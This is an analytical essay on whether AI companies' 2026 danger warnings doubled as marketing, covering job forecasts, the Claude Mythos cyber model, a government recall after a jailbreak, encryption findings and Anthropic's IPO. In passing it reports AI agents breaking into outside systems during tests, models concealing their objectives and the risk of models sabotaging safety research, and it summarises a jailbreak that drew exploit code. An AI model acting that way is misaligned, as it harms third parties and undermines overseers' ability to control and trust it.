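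Belief in the forecast can also reduce hiring directly. When Axios published Amodei's interview in 2025, it disclosed that its own managers had to explain why AI would not be doing a job before the company approved the position. Under such a rule, a manager who cannot predict what AI will do next year may be refused a new hire, even if AI never does the job. The forecast is then a performative expectation, one that helps cause the losses it describes. Nobody has shown how many employers follow such rules because of executives' warnings, and a company could adopt one because its own trials of AI went well.

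Evidence that the warnings increase sales is similarly incomplete. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose more than sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, and Amodei wrote in January that the company's value had grown more than sixfold in a year of speaking out on policy. The warnings did not prevent rapid growth, but Anthropic also released better models in those months. To separate the effect of the warnings from that of the models, researchers could compare purchases by employers who had heard the forecasts with those by similar employers who had not. They could test Olson's remark about vulnerable companies by comparing those companies' share prices just before and after an executive's warning on a day without a product launch.

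In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, a share that had not changed significantly since September 2025. Amodei's January essay appeared between the two polls. People may already have heard such warnings so often that another one made no difference.

### Softer language in mid-2026

By May 2026 some executives sounded less alarmed, but the change was uneven:

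| 2026 | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Amodei | If AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% can grow to fill people's time |
| 26 May | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI was unlikely to cause a "jobs apocalypse" |
| Late May | Chris Olah, Anthropic co-founder | There was "a real possibility" of AI displacing labour on a very large scale |
| June | Amodei | Lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" |

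Altman gave the clearest retraction. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) quoted him as "delighted to be wrong." CommBank, the Australian bank that hosted him, reported in *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026) that he said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He said the evidence had changed his mind, and the employment figures available in May supported him. The following month, OpenAI wrote in a published plan that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want." Newport welcomed this as ordinary, forgettable marketing.

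Amodei's position changed less than it seemed to. At a financial industry event in May, speaking beside Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, he invoked the Jevons paradox. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons had observed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because they found more uses for cheaper power. Similarly, if AI makes legal work cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that lawyers stay busy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, called this a very different framework from the earlier warnings. But Amodei had used both the paradox and the 90% example in January, when he said they applied to a stage that ends once machines can do nearly everything. In May he gave that stage more prominence and added that AI's speed might still cause "big disruption."

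Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei might have learned something from new evidence, or that the warnings might have become a political liability while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and faced uncertain regulation. A third possible explanation is that customers were growing uneasy about their AI bills, as Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% put their cost savings from AI below 10%. A company with savings that small has little reason to believe that AI is about to replace half its office workers, and may prefer to hear about practical benefits.

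The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) claimed that investors had privately asked founders to stop terrifying customers before the companies sold shares. The article appeared on a content-marketing site and attributed the claim to Newport, who heard it from unnamed investors, so it deserves little weight. The timing also fits the claim poorly. Anthropic filed its first paperwork for a share sale at the start of June, and within two weeks Amodei was warning again that job losses might be permanent, though he added that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom."

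The full filing in October was milder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much "like a normal company" as possible and was playing down the danger considerably. He thought the core of its business plan was still to have AI improve itself, the development that McCrory had said could upset McCrory's own reassuring forecast.

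## Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model that could break into software, Claude Mythos Preview, and would share it only with selected organisations. Anyone with access to the model could test this claim more easily than a forecast about jobs, which can take years to check. Nine weeks later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with new safeguards, but withdrew it after three days because of a US government order. These events raise three separate questions, each with different evidence: whether the ability was real, whether the restriction was justified, and whether the announcement promoted the company.

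### The April announcement

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities." A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. The company said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance.

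Anthropic described three examples, which the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine starting from an ordinary user's account.

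Anthropic gave defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. It had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and was also open to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced.

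Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. In the same sentence, it said its eventual goal was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale," which would require safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. News reports often included only the first half, so the later release looked like a bigger reversal than it was.

Anthropic also wrote that the danger was another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Drexler had argued much the same about molecular manufacturing, and in both cases the warning became a reason to build the technology faster.

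### Release, recall and return

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they flagged one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards and was available only to Glasswing participants, by then about 200 firms.

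On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) called the ban the government's most significant intervention in an AI company's operations to date.

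The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted, so the public had to rely on Anthropic and reporters for its contents. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak," a way of getting around a model's safeguards. An administration official said the government had earlier tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, a post relaying news from Axios.

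Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave more detail. Researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

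Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Public access returned the next day. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. On 22 June the Five Eyes intelligence allies warned in a joint statement of AI-assisted attacks on advanced systems: "The timeline is not years, it is months." NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reported that the statement named no AI company.

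In April, Anthropic told the public that this class of model was dangerous, and in June it told the government that a jailbreak of one such model was harmless. The claims are compatible because the April claim was about a model without safeguards, while the June claim was about what one technique had extracted from a model with them. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

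### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, meaning code or input that uses the flaw to make a program misbehave. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, assessed the two separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026).

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index and fitted a straight line to models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), meaning that at the earlier pace a model with its score would have appeared around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

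Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on several tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests, so those tests could not show which was better. Newer and harder tests showed a large gap between the two models.

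The index is not entirely independent of the companies. Some scores came from developers' own reports, and one of the four tests that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's. The British government's AI Security Institute supplied more independent evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation, the April version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done even once.

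The simulated networks were vulnerable by design. Tom Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. So there is good evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws, but much less evidence of what it could do to a bank or power company with a competent security team.

The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given defenders up to $100 million in free use of the model, and people who search harder find more flaws even with the same tool. A fair comparison would give an older model the same code and the same budget. The start-up AISLE offered some evidence on this, claiming that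 even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a known flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

Organisations that used the model gave mixed reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools had. That may be right, or the earlier tools may have left almost no flaws in curl to find.

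Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in searching for software flaws came partly from its skill at building exploits. A working exploit confirms that a flaw is real, so people waste less time on false alarms.

Anthropic's claim about exploits was therefore not hype. Its claim of a similar leap in finding flaws may be true, but it went beyond the public evidence. Rob Wiblin, who takes catastrophic risks seriously and hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made an alarmed video about the model within days of the announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he later put himself at "50/50" on that question.

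### What the delay achieved

Restricting a model can make sense even if it is only slightly better than the last one. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. He still thought its cybersecurity skills had crossed a threshold that made Project Glasswing necessary.

The best argument for delay is that people can repair software. Once a developer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, attackers gain nothing by knowing about it, so defenders benefit from searching first. OpenAI had no comparable remedy when it withheld GPT-2. By June, according to TechSpot, about 150 organisations with access to Mythos Preview had reported finding more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, though fixing them may take much longer than finding them.

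Anthropic chose who would get this head start, and most of its launch partners were very large companies. Customers of Apple or Microsoft benefit when those companies repair a product, but a small organisation with its own ageing software had to wait. The delay also could not last longer than Anthropic's lead. If other leading models kept catching up at the earlier pace, nine weeks was less than a third of that lead by Epoch AI's central estimate, but most of it at the low end of Epoch's interval.

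Anthropic put the model on sale in June, only two months after warning that it was too risky for the public. The company attributed the change to its safeguards. It had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch, and it offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat them. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, those outsiders found no "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. One external tester tried 30 publicly known techniques and got no help with harmful cybersecurity requests made in a single message.

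So the public was not getting the product Anthropic had withheld. However, the British institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, and Anthropic expected that someone would probably find one eventually. Anthropic also wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could," so it was both setting the safety standard and hurrying to meet it. The government's decision to lift its controls suggests that the flaw Amazon found was manageable, but it does not show that nine weeks was long enough.

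### Warning and advertisement

The April announcement promoted Anthropic. Alongside its warning, it included a chart of test scores, comments from partners and a price for later use, and the same sentences described the danger and the product. The next day, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the model "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough." This is a small example of the promotional effect, since few people outside the programme could have checked that claim by then.

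Anthropic's secrecy made other readers trust it less. Gary Marcus, the industry critic who had testified beside Altman in 2023, quoted an expert who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden" in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* The expert did not doubt all the results, but complained that nobody outside the company could evaluate the model and that Anthropic had not made clear what part people had played in finding the flaws. Marcus was less dismissive, and pointed out that AI can do harm without being AGI.

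The linguist Emily Bender has long objected that AI companies make unsubstantiated claims of power. Her objection was partly justified in April, when the public could examine only a small share of the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported. It applies less to the claim about exploits since the British institute and Epoch AI ran their tests.

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic meant the warning as publicity. Keeping the model from most customers cost it sales, which counts against that motive. But the $100 million was free use valued at Anthropic's own prices, so it cost the company less than that. It also let some of the world's richest businesses try a product they would later pay for. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power for a general release. Even in June, it planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity.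 There is no direct evidence that a capacity shortage influenced the decision in April.

By June, Anthropic was charging high prices despite the danger. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that it was twice the price of the Opus models and the company's most expensive release yet. However, customers were paying for general ability, because the safeguards blocked most of the hacking skills that Anthropic had warned about.

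The warnings may also have hurt Anthropic. Officials had heard for two months that such models were dangerous, which probably made them readier to act on Amazon's report. Their order took Anthropic's best products off the market for nearly three weeks, soon after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares. A company trying only to impress investors would not have wanted that. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order followed no transparent process. When it restored the models, it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all leading developers. Such rules would also bind its competitors, and Anthropic had already done much of the testing it proposed.

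OpenAI took a similar course in September, when it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince investors that business was sound while assuring governments that the risks were acceptable. OpenAI may have been copying a move that had brought Anthropic good publicity, or it may equally have reached the same abilities and seen the same danger.

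### Evidence that is unsafe to publish

Anyone who claims that a model can break into important software could prove it by publishing a working exploit. But if nobody has fixed the flaw yet, publishing it would help attackers cause the harm the warning is meant to prevent. Outsiders must therefore trust the company selling the model, or an intermediary who has seen the evidence. A dishonest company could take advantage of this by saying that its most impressive results were too dangerous to show.

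In April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of unrepaired flaws as a partial solution. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text. Changing even one letter of the text changes the hash, and nobody can practically recover the text from its hash. When Anthropic later releases a description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written that exact text by April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw exists or is serious.

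Each way of checking leaves something to trust:

| What the company does | What outsiders learn | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a flaw after its repair | Whether the flaw was real and how serious it was | That the unpublished flaws are similar |
| Publishes a hash now and the text later | That the company had the text by that date | Until it publishes, that the flaw is real |
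| Lets a government institute test the model | The institute's scores | That the tests resemble real targets |
| Tells a government, which confirms the finding | That an agency with no AI to sell vouches for it | What the finding is and how the agency checked it |

Claims are easiest to check when the full evidence can be published without causing harm. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other improved on an existing attack against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic could describe both in detail because neither affected any system in use.

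The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that outsiders could check the HAWK result much more easily than the AES result. They could run the HAWK program for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered secret keys and forged signatures. The AES result was a claim that an attack takes less work than before, so somebody had to check the reasoning. A computer can verify a formal proof of such a claim, but an expert may still have to judge whether the verified theorem is the one that matters.

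The findings a company can safely publish are mostly the ones that matter least to the public. Readers who judge a model by its published results may underestimate it, and they cannot tell by how much.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist attack by future quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use. The NSA called the threat significant, but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat." Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

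People who knew part of the secret added to the alarm. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions, including one from Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare. Prince wrote that his company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details. He advised readers to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which together protect much of the internet.

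Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the discovery the next day, telling journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say who had made the discovery. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The research in Martin's headline was a paper Anthropic had published that Monday about a theoretical attack on post-quantum methods. A reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic had nothing to do with the new discovery.

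On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards.

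Unlike the April announcement, this one offered no product and had a reassuring tone. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described it as part of an effort with the US government to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The companies also said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. This is a mildly costly signal, since replacing cryptography early takes money and staff, though the government was urging everybody to do it.

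The statement still made a large claim about AI's abilities, that unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in mathematics cryptographers had relied on. Two competing companies reported finding these weaknesses separately. The statement also made an argument that suited both companies, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It may therefore have impressed investors while calming the public.

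Whitehouse's confirmation makes the claim much more believable than Anthropic's word alone. His agency sells no AI and has expertise in cryptography. However, it learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he did not explain how anyone had checked it. If the British relied on the American assessment, the two governments count as only one source. Whitehouse also had reason to want people to take Britain's existing deadlines for changing cryptography seriously, and he used the discovery to insist that they "aren't optional." But he did not bring the deadlines forward, which he might have done if he wanted to exaggerate the danger.

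Because the companies kept the details secret, other people had to guess how they would be affected. The companies did not say, for example, whether their findings applied to the elliptic-curve mathematics that Bitcoin uses to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. The Rupture Brief reported that Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Outsiders may be able to judge the discovery once enough systems have changed over and the details are safe to publish. In April Anthropic had published hashes and promised to reveal the flaws once they were repaired, but the December statement contained no hashes and no commitment to publish the mathematics later.

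## Resignations, a share offering and lawsuits, September to November 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His posts reached far more people than earlier warnings from inside the industry, and several researchers still at Anthropic supported him. Dario Amodei then called for slower development. In November Anthropic held the largest public share offering on record. By then two groups of plaintiffs had sued AI companies over their leaders' statements about the danger or about slowing down. The public, officials, investors and courts all had to assess much the same warnings.

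### A post with 169 million views

Coxon was 27. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He estimated a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026).

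Similar statements by earlier insiders had drawn far fewer views. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril," and drew about 1 million views in two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared these figures with Coxon's, which had already passed 100 million. Coxon's count had reached 169 million by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). One person can account for several views, so the number of readers was probably much smaller.

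Lichtenberg offered two explanations for the difference. The first is that by September many Americans were already angry about AI for other reasons, especially the data centres that companies wanted to build near their homes. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The second is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. Luck can start a cascade, for example if a popular account happens to share a post early.

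A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach does not make him more credible than Sharma. Events between the two resignations may also have contributed to his reach, because readers could connect his warning to actual incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

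His colleagues' replies also made the warning harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (State of AI, 2026) notes that most headlines left out Hubinger's statement that current models posed little risk.

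Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him," and on 12 September he published his essay asking for a coordinated slowdown. But Amodei thinks a careful company reduces the danger by staying at the front of the race, while Coxon thought that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. This is a disagreement about fact, so the blogger paddo was wrong to conclude that the two men had never disagreed about the facts.

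### Washington's reaction

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell." Cruz was one of the Republicans who, by late 2024, had accused companies of using such warnings to obtain favourable rules, but the warnings still had some effect on him. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

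Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official rejected the warning and called it a "doom loop." The Pentagon was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk." A Pentagon official therefore had a reason to disparage people from Anthropic, and Anthropic had a reason to appear conscientious. President Trump also played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary.

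### Alarm and advertising at once

Coxon expected people to doubt him and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, replied in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the risks could be real and that a warning can be sincere and still work as marketing. He argued that companies hoping to become the most valuable businesses in history need investors to believe they sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He also joked that such a powerful machine should be able to handle ordinary tasks like answering work emails.

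Serazio thought that warnings from Coxon and Amodei were part of this sales pitch, "intentional or not." His argument is about the warnings' promotional effect, so it does not depend on whether either man was sincere.

The reasoning behind the joke about emails is flawed because the ability to do great harm does not imply the ability to do useful work. For example, a virus can kill millions of people but cannot answer an email. The argument is stronger for warnings about AI that can carry out research or run a company's computer systems, since customers would pay for those abilities if they could control them.

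Some of Serazio's own evidence also counts against him. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The commercials showed people using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter, so the companies chose reassurance when they paid for advertising. He also calls AI deeply unpopular, which suggests that fear has not won over the people who are supposed to adopt it. He could answer that the companies aim commercials at households and talk of extinction at investors. That is plausible, but he would need evidence from investors to support it.

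The technology critic Paris Marx accused AI companies of deliberately stoking fear of AI for profit, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026). According to the subheading, stories about escaped AI agents generate press and impress investors, while the greater threat is the environmental harm that the companies do. This combines the charge of promotional intent with the distraction argument. Marx compared the idea of a superintelligence turning on humanity to the plot of a science fiction film, and advised readers not to treat the industry as the most trustworthy source on its own future.

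That is sensible advice about companies, but some of the stories about escaped agents do not rest on the companies' word alone. Hugging Face was a real victim outside OpenAI. Veiga reported that observers noted people had disabled some safeguards before the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, so "escaped" may make the models sound more independent than they were. But a company that admits its product broke into another firm's computers could be sued over it, which makes this an expensive way to get publicity.

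### What Coxon stood to gain

A company that issues a warning keeps its product and can profit if the warning impresses people, whereas an employee who resigns gives up a salary and usually any chance of promotion. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have started to vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her.

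He still had shares in OpenAI, so he could gain if fear raised the value of every leading AI company, although he had accused OpenAI of irresponsibility too. He could also have gained attention, and he got more of it than most people do. But he left the AI industry altogether, and if he had waited two months, he could have collected his first Anthropic shares and then given the same warning. His resignation was therefore a costly signal, though how costly depends on how many shares he gave up.

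Coxon was also in a position to know what people inside the companies believe, which outsiders cannot easily check. Hubinger and Marks, who had more to lose by speaking because they still worked at Anthropic, said the same. Their agreement is good evidence that many people at Anthropic are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right, since they read the same research and talk to one another. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would.

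The replies from serving staff looked more suspicious to some readers because they came weeks before the share offering. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications mistake or calculated "fear marketing." State of AI argued that a mistake was more likely, since no bank selling shares in a company wants the company's head of alignment to announce that there is no plan. State of AI's articles also serve as marketing for the company that runs the site, but this argument does not depend on the site's reputation. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) made the same point with a mock risk disclosure about employees who are free to "scare the hell out of everyone on a random Tuesday."

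### What Anthropic told investors

On 1 June, three months before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document for people who may buy its shares. The public version appeared on 26 October, and 93 of its 335 pages listed risks. SpaceX, which also makes AI models, had devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its own prospectus to risks, Ortutay reported.

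Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy, and that some people within the company shared this concern. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It also wrote that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure whether they were safe. Nolan quoted the company as saying that an AI catastrophe might cause more damage than any single insurer, or perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover.

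Several of these risks are also claims about what the product can do. Anthropic told investors that its models wrote a growing share of its code and increasingly did its research, "including our safety research." A model with the wrong goals could sabotage that work, but investors also had a reason to buy, because a company whose product can do research may improve faster than its competitors. On 2 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it might "imminently" reach what its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI," according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Such progress could trigger extra safety rules under that policy, but an investor could also reasonably read the statement as a forecast of rapid growth.

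Mills called the list the wildest set of risk factors in the history of share offerings, while Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of controlling AI as a fairly ordinary one. Mills was comparing the prospectus with those of other companies. Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere, and by that standard the prospectus is mild:

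| Subject | What people at Anthropic said in public | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Controlling future AI | Hubinger said there was no plan yet for superintelligence | The ability to measure how safe models are "may decline" |
| Speed | Amodei warned that agents might take over the internet in six to twelve months | Safety measures might lag behind, leading to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" |

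The site State of AI had predicted seven weeks earlier that Anthropic would describe catastrophe mainly as a source of regulation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, because securities law usually deals with risk in those forms. The prediction was mostly right, though Anthropic also stated the danger to humanity directly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that a document written for investors has little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public.

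Shareholders can sue a company if its prospectus contains a false statement or omits something important. This gives companies a reason to list even dangers they doubt, because they are unlikely to lose a suit over a listed danger that never arrives but may lose a great deal over an omitted one that does. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the company believes it. Investors can also sue over exaggerated good news, so a claim about revenue or ability deserves more trust in a prospectus than on a stage.

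The sentence about accelerated progress belongs to both categories. It is good news for investors, but it appears among the risks, where a company can include it out of caution. That makes the list of risks one of the safest places for a company to impress investors with what its models might soon do. Anthropic also had an honest reason to include the sentence, because the extra safety rules might delay its products.

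In the same list, Anthropic told investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It also conceded that the returns on its safety spending were unclear (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). These passages contradict the idea that Anthropic regarded talk of danger purely as an asset, although lawyers had reason to make the list as long as possible. Ortutay thought that AI's enormous risk and enormous potential were together, in some ways, the company's main selling point.

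### Did the warnings raise the price?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. Anthropic was then worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Terrats (2026) noted in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that the shares had fallen below $83 within a week. By 4 December, however, they were about 45% above that price.

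Investors bought shares despite two months of alarm, but the sale does not show that the alarm attracted them, because they had other reasons to buy. Rijo reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Stronger models may also explain both the warnings and the demand, because they give researchers more to fear and customers more to pay for. Warnings and demand can therefore rise together even if neither affects the other.

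A rough calculation shows how much revenue alone might explain. Around the time of the confidential filing in June, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. The offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, which is the first-day value with the 17% rise taken off. Dividing each figure by four times the revenue of the nearest quarter gives:

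June: $965 billion ÷ (4 × $11.6 billion) ≈ 21

November: $1,500 billion ÷ (4 × $17.0 billion) ≈ 22

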